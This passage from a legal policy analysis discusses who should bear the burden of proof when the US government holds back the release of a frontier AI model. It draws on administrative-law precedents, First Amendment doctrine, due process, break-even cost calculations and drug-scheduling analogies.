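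The default standard of proof comes from *Steadman v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1981). The commission had permanently barred a mutual fund manager from working with any investment adviser, and he argued that such a severe penalty required clear and convincing evidence. The Court held that Congress had chosen "more likely than not" for hearings under the Administrative Procedure Act. It added that Congress may choose a different standard if the Constitution allows it.

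Both defaults apply only when a statute requires the agency to decide "on the record" after a hearing. Otherwise, a court may ask only whether the agency's decision was rational, as the court did in Vanda's challenge to the FDA.

The Act also exempts some decisions that do require a hearing, including those that rest solely on inspections, tests or elections. An agency might invoke that exemption for a hold based on test results, but the argument would probably fail because officials must also judge how people would misuse the model. Congress has separately exempted export controls from most of the Act, so these defaults did not bind the Commerce Department when it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

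If the government has to go to court instead, the usual standard is also "more likely than not." In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that this standard governs civil suits unless a statute or the Constitution requires more, or in rare cases, such as when the government takes "unusual coercive action" against an individual. Courts have applied that exception to deportation and loss of citizenship. A developer could argue that a ban on its main product is unusually coercive, but it would have trouble comparing itself to someone facing deportation.

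### The benzene decision

The government must also know what it has to prove. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had no direct evidence that benzene caused leukaemia at 10 parts per million, but it presumed that a carcinogen has no safe level unless someone clearly proves otherwise, and it set the limit as low as industry could manage.

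The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality (the largest group of justices on the winning side, but not a majority), concluded that OSHA could regulate only a "significant" risk, because a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. OSHA had argued that unless industry carried the burden of proof, the agency would have to wait for workers to die before it could act. Stevens replied that OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but didn't need anything close to scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, even if that meant regulating too much.

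Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He acknowledged that choosing a threshold between these levels would be largely a matter of policy.

Only three justices joined the passage on "more likely than not", though later courts have treated the need for a significant risk as settled law. The decision also interprets only one statute, and Stevens observed that Congress had deliberately put the burden of proof on manufacturers in pesticide law. The EPA can therefore suspend a pesticide more easily than the words "imminent hazard" suggest. Once the agency has presented evidence of a likely hazard, the manufacturer must show that its product is safe.

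Stevens's odds are hard to apply to AI because they describe the danger to one person. On the invented figures for Model M, release carried a 1 in 420 chance of a disaster within a year. If the disaster killed 1,000 of about 340 million Americans, an average person's chance of dying in it would be about 7 in a billion. That is close to the odds in Stevens's glass of water example, yet few people would call a 1 in 420 chance of 1,000 deaths insignificant. A hold statute that borrowed the phrase "significant risk" would need to specify whether it meant the risk to each person or the risk of the event.

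In 1987 OSHA adopted the same limit again, this time with an estimate that a working lifetime of exposure at 10 parts per million would cause roughly 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. The agency could therefore meet its burden of proof, and the estimated risk was far above one in a thousand. But this took nine years, during which employers could lawfully expose workers to the old level.

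### Who holds the information

The main argument for putting the burden on the developer, made by supporters of a strict hold, is that the developer has most of the evidence and can most easily produce more. If the government has to prove the danger, a developer may be better off not looking for it. Chemical companies had this incentive before 2016.

The Supreme Court has observed that it is ordinarily unfair to make someone prove facts that only their opponent knows. But in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), it refused to put the burden of proof on schools in disputes with parents over the education of disabled children, even though schools have more information and expertise. The Court reasoned that Congress had already addressed that advantage by giving parents access to the school's records and a right to an independent evaluation.

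On that reasoning, a developer's superior knowledge justifies a duty to disclose, and justifies putting the burden of persuasion on the developer only if disclosure isn't enough. It may not be enough for frontier models. An outside expert can read a child's school file in an afternoon, but a government team that receives a model's weights still lacks the developer's experience of training it. The case for putting the burden on the developer therefore depends on how many testers the government has and how experienced they are, and it would be weaker if Congress funded a good testing office.

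One argument for putting the burden on the government is that releasing software is normally lawful, and people don't have to justify ordinary activity to an official before they begin. A government that must prove its case also has to identify the danger, which gives the developer something to answer or fix. If the developer carries the burden, an official can reject one explanation after another without ever saying what would be good enough.

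A developer can reasonably bear the burden of proving a specific, measurable claim about its model, but not the claim that the model is safe. Opponents of a developer's burden are therefore only partly right when they also argue that nobody can prove a negative. Suppose a statute required Model M's developer to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to get past the model's safeguards succeed. If the attempts were independent, about 3,000 failures in a row would establish that with 95 per cent confidence. The testers' 200 attempts could not have done so even if every one had failed, because that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 1.5 per cent. Software can easily make 3,000 attempts, but no number of attempts can show that nobody will ever invent a better technique.

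### Splitting the burden

One compromise is to make the developer produce the evidence and the government prove the danger. This works well if the developer's files show whether the model is dangerous. They may show that an earlier version of Model M helped people with harder laboratory steps, in which case the government would probably win. If the developer refuses to hand over the files, the decision-maker can assume that they contain evidence against it, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. The unfinished cyber test would count against the government, whose testers are late.

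The compromise fails if the developer never ran the relevant experiment, because it can then hand over everything it has and still win for lack of evidence. The duty to produce evidence must therefore include a duty to run a published list of tests. Even then, the government will lose some cases in which the developer has cooperated fully and the danger is real but unproven. Supporters of a strict hold won't accept that. They could copy an arrangement that a federal appeals court once approved for coal mine operators, in which the government had to present evidence first but the operator had "the ultimate burden of persuasion" (reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter, 1977). Congress would have to write that split into the statute, because the court based it partly on a reading of the 1946 Act that the Supreme Court later rejected in *Greenwich Collieries*.

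Labour law splits the burden of proof in a more promising way. If a worker claims that an employer fired him for supporting a union, the worker's side must first prove that hostility to the union contributed to the decision. The employer must then prove that it would have fired him anyway. The Court in *Greenwich Collieries* said that this is consistent with the Administrative Procedure Act, because the employer carries the burden only on its own defence.

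A hold statute could similarly require the government to prove that a model has a dangerous capability, and then require the developer to prove that its safeguards contain that capability. Each side would have to prove what it is best placed to investigate. The table compares the arrangements, assuming that Model M's developer has no further evidence to offer.

| Arrangement | What the government must prove | What the developer must do | Likely result for Model M |
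|---|---|---|---|
| Government carries the burden | A significant risk, safeguards included | Nothing | Release |
| Developer produces, government persuades | The same | Hand over its records and run listed tests | Release |
| Burden split by issue | A dangerous capability | Prove that the safeguards contain it | Hold, if specialists link the laboratory task to a real weapon |
| Developer carries the burden | Nothing, once testers report a worrying finding | Prove that there is no significant risk | Hold |

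Splitting the burden by issue would be hard on developers that publish their weights. Users can remove the safeguards from a published model, so the developer would nearly always lose once the government had proved a dangerous capability. The resulting restriction, which supporters of open models would call a ban, would apply only to models with a proven dangerous capability, and the developer could still offer access through its own servers.

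Congress could also use a rebuttable presumption. Under the rules in Ondecko's case, if a miner with black lung disease had worked in the mines for at least ten years, the department presumed that the work had caused the disease unless someone showed otherwise. A hold statute could presume a dangerous capability whenever a listed test's result exceeded a published level. Developers would know the level in advance, and officials would not have to argue over the test's significance each time.

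### Prior restraint

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, could limit how Congress assigns the burden of proof. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. If releasing a model is speech, a release hold is a prior restraint, and Congress may have to put the burden on the government. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that courts would probably still allow a licensing scheme for models if it had the right procedural safeguards.

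Those safeguards come mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that a censor must bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected, and must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time. The court must then decide promptly.

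Anthropic's draft bill would come close to meeting these conditions because the Commerce Department would have to go to court and prove its case. The FRONTIER Act would be further from meeting them because a developer generally couldn't ask a court to review the evidence for a provisional order. A review that simply continued past its deadline, as the EPA's reviews of new chemicals do, would be the furthest from meeting them.

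*Freedman* may not apply in full, though. In a 1990 case about licences for sexually oriented businesses in Dallas, three justices thought the city did not have to go to court or carry the burden of proof, because it was not judging the content of particular works and an applicant whose business depended on a licence had every reason to sue. A frontier developer has the same reason to sue. In 2002 the Court held that a permit rule for events in Chicago's parks did not need *Freedman*'s safeguards, because the rule did not depend on the content of the speech.

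Whether a release hold is content-neutral may depend on the test it is based on. Model M's cyber test measures whether the model can break into a network, which looks like conduct. The laboratory trial measures whether the model's biology advice is useful. An order based on that trial would restrict the model because of what it tells people, which is much closer to a content-based rule. The government would then have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

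Mark and Scher think that preventing biological attacks could satisfy even that test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in skills such as peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. The case helps the government defend a hold based on a speculative danger. But the ban applied to help for named terrorist groups, while a release hold would also keep Model M from millions of harmless users.

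The government would have to prove much more if a court treated a hold like a ban on a newspaper article. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not met its heavy burden to justify stopping newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely" cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Officials could not meet that test for Model M, because the chance of disaster is 1 in 420.

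In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal trial court in Wisconsin barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom, but wrongly ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. The ruling is the closest precedent for blocking dangerous technical knowledge, but a weak one. Mark and Scher note that the government had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do and has nothing comparable for AI.

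### Are models or their outputs speech?

Lawyers disagree about whether any of this protects a model, partly because the answer may differ for its human-written code, its weights and its outputs.

The nearest precedents concern encryption software, which the government restricted under export-control law in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. In 1999, a panel of a federal appeals court ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be expression. It also held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code,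 but said judges must also consider what the code does.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, because weights instruct a machine and nobody reads them to learn another person's ideas. If they are right, a hold on publishing Model M's weights might raise no speech problem. They also point out that courts have often upheld restrictions on software, including software for making untraceable guns, because of what it does.

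Others focus on the people who use the model. TechFreedom argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) that the public has a right to receive information, whatever its origin. On this view, it doesn't matter that a chatbot has no opinions to express, because its readers can still learn from it. FIRE, a free-speech group, warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the government would have almost unlimited power over AI if outputs had no protection.

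In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, Özden (2026) argues separately that because Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of values, forcing the company to make a model with different values would compel it to express something it rejects. This argument is strong against an order to change a model's views on surveillance, but weaker against a hold that depends only on whether the model can help someone make a weapon, because such a hold would not require Anthropic to endorse anything.

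EFF, the digital rights group that brought Bernstein's case, applied the "code is speech" principle to the June export controls on Anthropic's models. It said such controls are especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards, but accepted that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may justify limited regulation.

The first federal court to face the question of whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output avoided answering it. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected, and Garcia replied that output is not speech unless a person intends to communicate a message. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that the parties also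 argued over an old case about a talking cat named Blackie.

Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the suit against Character AI to proceed in May 2025, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* notes that she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. That could matter more to a release hold than the rest of the ruling, because a developer could assert its users' right in the same way to challenge a hold.

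Lyons (2026), who thinks the First Amendment protects many chatbot outputs, writes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case settled without a final answer. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* points out that a Georgia state court had suggested that outputs could be expressive speech.

In September 2026, a federal judge in Montana ruled that the state could not enforce its law on AI deepfakes in elections against a former legislator and his political committee. *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (O'Neil, 2026) describes the dispute. The same month, on different facts, a judge in Minnesota refused to block a state ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he found the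 balance of hardships "weighs heavily in favor of the state".

The Montana case concerned a person's own political message, which the First Amendment protects whether or not he uses AI to make it. The Minnesota ban is closer to a hold because it restricts what a tool can do, but the judge was deciding only whether to suspend the ban during the lawsuit. Developers who wait to sue may also weaken their case. The judge counted xAI's delay of almost three months against its claim of irreparable harm, a point that Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticised.

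A Supreme Court case about therapists may matter more than any of these. In March 2026 the Court reversed a decision that had upheld Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Round-Up* (2026). The lower court had treated talk therapy as professional conduct that involves speech only incidentally. If a licensed counsellor's advice isn't merely conduct, a developer can argue that a chatbot's advice about biology isn't either. The government could reply that the counsellor is a person speaking to a client, and that instructions for making a weapon are more dangerous than a counsellor's advice.

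### Due process and the standard of proof

Even if a model isn't speech, the Constitution bars the government from taking property or liberty without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits without a prior hearing, and set out three factors for judging such cases. Courts consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and whether better procedure would prevent it, and the government's interest, including the cost of that procedure.

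Model M's developer could lose weeks of revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors. A mistake is quite likely because the main evidence is a trial with 60 people. But the government has a very strong interest in preventing mass deaths, so it could probably impose a short hold first and give the developer a hearing soon afterwards.

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) supports this. New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug, under a rule that presumed the trainer was responsible. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing based on the test. But it ruled against the state because the law didn't guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards, and he might have served the whole suspension before anyone heard his side.

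The *Mathews* factors can also determine the standard of proof. In 1982 the Court used them to require clear and convincing evidence before a state permanently ends a parent's rights to a child. A developer could argue that a permanent ban on a model worth billions should also require stronger proof than "more likely than not". It would probably lose, because the Court has reserved stricter standards mainly for threats to people's liberty, family or citizenship. Congress could still choose a stricter standard.

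In *Addington v. Texas*, a psychiatric commitment case, the Supreme Court declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to meet that standard. Forecasts of how people will misuse an AI model are at least as uncertain. A judge following *Addington* would therefore consider what the available tests can prove before deciding how much proof to require.

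A developer must also have a legal interest to protect. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a later version of Mark and Scher's paper, the government must define clearly when a developer acquires an interest in its model. If a statute lets a developer release a finished model unless an agency objects, the developer has a strong claim to a hearing before it loses that right. Its claim is weaker if the statute requires approval before any release. The choice of default therefore affects the constitutional argument as well as the burden of proof.

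### What a court would have to decide

The June suspension might have led to a ruling on some of these issues, but the Commerce Department lifted its controls after eighteen days. A future court could avoid deciding the hardest issue, whether a model is speech, by assuming that it is and upholding the hold anyway, as courts have sometimes done with other software.

If a court held that releasing a model is speech, it would have to choose between *Freedman* and the far stricter standard from the Pentagon Papers case. *Freedman* would allow a short hold if the government carried the burden of proof and a judge ruled quickly, while the Pentagon Papers standard would rule out nearly every hold based on pre-release tests. The government would also lose much of the deference that helped the FDA against Vanda, because judges examine the evidence for themselves in First Amendment cases. Anthropic's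 "without deference" clause would therefore add less than its critics fear.

If a model isn't speech, Congress would be largely free to put the burden on either side. The courts would still have to decide how soon a developer must get a hearing, and whether a long hold requires stronger proof than a short one.

Informal pressure may keep these questions out of court. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the administration's review as a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that the executive order's rejection of mandatory preclearance means little if officials can severely restrict a model soon after its release.

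In an informal system, the developer carries the burden of proof. The Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing someone else's speech. But a developer that agreed to delay its own model would have to prove that officials had coerced it, which is hard to do after a private conversation. It would also have to sue the officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

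## How the cost of error changes from extension to prohibition

People usually disagree about the burden of proof because they disagree about which mistake is worse. If officials allow Model M's release and it helps someone start an epidemic, thousands of people may die. If they hold a harmless model, the developer loses sales and its customers go without a better product. The second mistake gets worse the longer the hold lasts, which is why some people want the standard of proof to rise over time.

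### The break-even rule

A calculation shows how much the length of a hold should matter. Let p be the chance that releasing a model causes a harm the hold would avert, H the size of that harm in dollars, and C the cost of holding a model that turns out to be harmless.

If officials release the model, the expected loss is p × H. If they hold it, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C, because the hold is a mistake only if the model is harmless. Holding is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

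p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a hold costs the developer and its customers a combined $10 million a day. This figure is invented to illustrate how the break-even probability changes.

| Length of hold | Cost if the model is harmless | Break-even chance, harm of $1 billion | Harm of $10 billion | Harm of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $300 million | 23% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 days | $900 million | 47% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
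| One year | $3.65 billion | 78% | 27% | 3.5% |

In this table, only the year-long hold to avert a $1 billion harm requires the harm to be likely before the hold is worthwhile. Every other hold is worthwhile at a chance below 50 per cent, so requiring the government to prove that severe harm is likely would block some justified holds. Holding a model for as long as a worrying finding stays open can also be a mistake, because a 1 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster justifies a 90-day hold but not a year-long one.

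The formula assigns no cost to holding a dangerous model, although customers may find such a model useful too. If the hold costs C whether or not the model is dangerous, the break-even chance becomes C/H. This hardly changes the figures for a $100 billion disaster. For a $1 billion harm, it raises the 30-day figure to 30 per cent and rules out the year-long hold, which would cost $3.65 billion, more than the harm itself.

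For Model M, the invented estimates of each link between a test result and a disaster gave a 1 in 420 chance of mass deaths within a year. At those odds, a 30-day hold is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than about $126 billion. US agencies commonly value preventing a death at about $13 million, so that equals just under 10,000 deaths. A year-long hold is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than about $1.5 trillion, or roughly 118,000 deaths. The decision therefore depends heavily on how many people an attack would kill, and Model M's tests provide no evidence about that.

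### Postponed harm, rivals and learning

The rule assumes that the hold prevents the whole harm. If the developer releases the model unchanged on day 60 instead of day 30, attackers start a month later. The hold helps only if somebody uses the time, for example by repairing the model's safeguards or patching hospital networks. If a 30-day hold prevents a tenth of the expected harm, the break-even chance rises from 0.3 to 2.9 per cent for a $100 billion disaster, and from 23 to 75 per cent for a $1 billion one.

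Rivals can reduce the benefit in the same way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022 but withheld it for fear of starting an arms race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes his estimate that "probably the world gained a few months", at a clear business cost to Anthropic. A statutory hold would apply to every American developer, but it would avert less harm if a foreign company were about to publish a similar model. Even then, a few months can be valuable to people repairing software.

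Officials may also learn something during a hold. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model will cause $10 billion of harm. Releasing it has an expected cost of $500 million, and a year-long prohibition has an expected cost of about $3.5 billion, so release is the better of the two. But if a 30-day extension let testers run a perfect test, officials could release the model if it passed and keep holding it if it failed. The expected cost would fall to $285 million.

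Whether an extension is worthwhile depends heavily on the accuracy of the test. Suppose instead that the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, and that officials hold every flagged model for the rest of the year. The expected cost of extending and testing is then about $700 million, more than the expected cost of releasing the model immediately. If the test wrongly flags only 2 per cent of harmless models, the cost falls to about $450 million and the extension is worthwhile again. An agency that asks for more time should therefore have to name the test it will run and its likely error rates.

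Publishing a model's weights strengthens the case for a hold, because the developer can't withdraw them if misuse appears. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, officials can cut off access after misuse begins. If doing so would prevent nine tenths of a $100 billion disaster, the remaining harm is $10 billion, and the break-even chance of disaster for a 30-day hold rises from 0.3 to 2.9 per cent. The same evidence can therefore justify holding back a model's weights while letting the developer sell access to it.

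### Error costs in drug approval

Researchers have done a similar calculation for drugs, using health data. By convention, a drug trial has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of favouring a drug that doesn't work. In *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, a review of such conventions, Grieve (2024) calls the usual error rates arbitrary and objects that they ignore the relative seriousness of each mistake.

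Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looked for the false-approval rate that would do patients the least harm overall. An earlier version with the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method in detail. Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects without benefit, and rejecting an effective one leaves them with the disease. The researchers scored both harms on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They scored side effects at 0.07 for every drug, prostate cancer at 0.05, and pancreatic cancer, which has few effective treatments, at 0.71. They assumed that each drug had an even chance of working.

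They also count the harm of delay. Adding one patient to each half of a trial postpones an effective drug for everyone who needs it, which they treat as 0.004 per cent as harmful as rejecting the drug outright. With 1,000 patients in each half, the delay is as harmful as a 4 per cent chance of rejecting a drug that works.

| Disease | Best rate of wrongly approving an ineffective drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
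|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Diabetes | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | 2,414 |

These figures come from the 2015 version. The published paper gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. These are error rates for a trial, so they are not comparable with the break-even chances for a hold. The conventional 2.5 per cent is far too strict for the deadliest disease and a little too lenient for the milder ones. The best trial for pancreatic cancer is less than half the size of the one for prostate cancer, because patients with pancreatic cancer lose more by waiting for certainty.

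The method supports a legal standard that changes with the stakes, but the numbers are much harder to find for AI than for medicine. The worst outcome for a patient is that patient's own death, and health statistics show how often it happens. An AI model could harm one hospital's patients or a large part of a country. In the table above, an official who chose $1 billion for H would need a chance about 77 times as high as one who chose $100 billion before imposing a 30-day hold. If Congress wants the agency to use this method, it should require the agency to publish its assumptions about harm before the agency sees a particular model.

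Incentives also weaken a developer's argument for leniency on the ground that a hold would be expensive. According to *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), companies may submit many unpromising drugs for trials if the FDA's standard is too loose. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) assumes that a trial costs $200 million and suggests that the agency might relax its standard for less lucrative drugs, since a company has less to gain by gambling on a weak one. High expected revenue makes a wrongful hold more costly, but it also gives the developer a stronger reason to submit a poorly tested model.

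*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that the FDA's draft guidance would let a sponsor use a trial design that isn't tied to the usual false-positive rate, if the FDA agrees and the sponsor justifies the design in other ways. An AI agency could make similar agreements before a hold starts.

### What delay has cost so far

The figure of $10 million a day is invented because there is little public evidence on the real cost, though developers' own decisions offer some clues. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months. At $10 million a day, that would have cost about $1.2 billion.

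Amodei disclosed further delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had accepted "costly delays" to commercial release and internal use. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Reports conflict about what else Anthropic delayed. Johnson describes a six-week delay to a release, but a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks to the pre-training of the next model, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also calls it a training delay. Because the six-week delay may have affected training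 rather than release, it is poor evidence of what a release hold costs.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter, welcomed a lower chance of a disaster, or reacted to something else that day. The rise is still hard to reconcile with a claim that any pause would ruin a developer. But Anthropic chose when to pause and can resume when it likes. A compulsory hold could begin in the same week as a rival's launch, so it would probably cost a developer more than a voluntary delay.

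OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through something closer to a government hold. In June the administration asked the company to release the model first to a short list of trusted partners, and officials would approve access "customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). Because the delay was so short and some customers were already paying, it shows little about the cost of waiting a year.

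The best evidence about users comes from Italy, which lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from its privacy regulator. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass the ban rose. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) later replaced that paper and reported a more mixed result. Less experienced programmers briefly did better without ChatGPT, and experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks.

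A summary of separate research by WashU (2023) reports that the gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened during the ban, because small investors had lost a tool for understanding companies. The effect was greatest for firms that few analysts followed.

These studies probably understate how much people would lose today, since the models are much better and more people depend on them. However, Italy took away a product that people were already using, whereas a release hold leaves them with the current model, so they lose only the new model's improvements over it.

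The public may lose much less than the developer does, because customers who can't buy Model M may buy a competitor's model instead. If $8 million of the $10 million a day moves to other companies, the public cost of a year-long hold is $730 million, and the break-even chance for a $1 billion harm falls from 78 to 42 per cent. A court protecting the developer's rights will look at the $10 million, but an agency deciding what is best for the public should use a figure nearer to $2 million.

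### Temporary and permanent drug scheduling

Section 811 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* sets separate rules for temporary and permanent drug bans. Under the Controlled Substances Act, the Attorney General can place a drug in Schedule I, the category with the strictest controls, and usually delegates this power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

| | Temporary order | Permanent rule |
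|---|---|---|
| Finding | Control is necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety" | High potential for abuse, no accepted medical use, and no accepted safety under medical supervision |
| Evidence to consider | The pattern of abuse, its extent, and the risk to public health | Those factors and five more, including the drug's effects and the state of scientific knowledge |
| Role of the health department | It may comment | Its scientific findings are binding, and it can veto control |
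| Procedure | 30 days' notice | A hearing on the record |
| Duration | Two years, plus one if permanent proceedings are pending | No end date |

To make the restriction permanent, the government must prove different facts in a formal hearing, with the agreement of a department that has medical expertise, but it need not show a more imminent or more serious hazard. The default standard of proof in that hearing is "more likely than not". The statute states no standard of proof for a temporary order and bars judicial review of it, although the Supreme Court held in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a criminal defendant can still challenge the order.

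The time limit gives the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) a reason to start permanent proceedings, because it can't extend a temporary order into a third year without them. In an ordinary case, the DEA (2017) extended the temporary status of three substances after starting those proceedings. But Congress has lengthened these limits before. Until 2012, a temporary order lasted one year, with a possible six-month extension. A 2018 House committee report describes a bill, never enacted, that would have let some temporary orders run for five years.

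### How the fentanyl order became permanent

On 6 February 2018 the DEA issued a temporary order covering "fentanyl-related substances", a class of chemicals similar in structure to the opioid fentanyl. Earlier orders had generally named individual drugs. This class contains thousands of chemicals, and nobody knows what many of them do to people. The DEA never began permanent proceedings for the whole class, probably because it could not have made the required findings about each chemical's abuse potential and medical use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025).

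Without those proceedings, the DEA had no power to extend the two-year order. Congress passed an extension on 6 February 2020, exactly two years after the order, and renewed it several more times. The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) put the class in Schedule I permanently in July 2025, after the emergency order had lasted almost seven and a half years.

Congress did not need the evidence that the DEA lacked, because the required statutory findings bind only the agency. The time limit also restrained the DEA but not Congress. Opponents of a low threshold for AI can fairly cite this as a case where a temporary order became a permanent ban before anyone had established that most of the banned products were dangerous.

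The break-even rule makes the decision to ban fentanyl-related chemicals as a class easier to defend. Traffickers could escape a ban on one chemical by altering the molecule, and these chemicals can kill in tiny doses. Few of them had lawful customers, so a mistaken ban cost little in lost sales. The same reasoning would not support a permanent ban on a class of AI models with millions of potential users.

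A mistaken drug ban causes other harms, however. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes an argument that the class may include inactive substances. It also reports concerns that people may face prosecution for unwittingly possessing a fentanyl analogue, and that Schedule I status may lead to harsh mandatory minimum sentences for some offences. Several bills would have created a fast way to remove a chemical that turned out to pose little risk, but the 2025 Act left removal to the DEA's ordinary procedure, which can take years.

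### Repeated renewal as a hidden prohibition

Congress at least had to vote publicly each time it extended the fentanyl order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary alone could renew a 90-day order any number of times, with a new written finding for each renewal.

An agency can apply the break-even rule honestly at every renewal and still keep a model off the market for far too long. Suppose officials see a 30 per cent chance that a model will do $1 billion of harm. That is above the 23 per cent they need for a 30-day extension, so they extend the hold. A month later nothing has changed, so they extend it again. Twelve extensions have an expected cost of about $2.5 billion, to avert an expected harm of $300 million.

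Officials mistakenly counted the same $1 billion as the benefit of every extension while counting only 30 days of cost. They should have compared the harm with the cost of the whole period they would probably need to resolve the finding. Congress could require the agency to estimate that period at each renewal. The developer's past losses don't justify releasing a dangerous model, but five extensions without progress are good evidence that the finding will take much longer to resolve than officials first thought.

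A cap on the total length would be simpler. Once the extensions reached the cap, the agency would have to meet the requirements for a prohibition or let the developer release the model. The three years allowed in drug law would be far too long for a frontier model. A cap of a few months would apply those requirements at about the time a hold starts to have the same effect as a prohibition.

### Stronger proof, a new finding or more procedure

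American law does not always require stronger proof for a permanent order than for a temporary one. The FDA can end a Phase 1 drug trial on nearly the same grounds it uses to pause one, though it must follow more procedure. Permanently scheduling a drug requires more procedure than temporarily scheduling it, and also requires additional findings.

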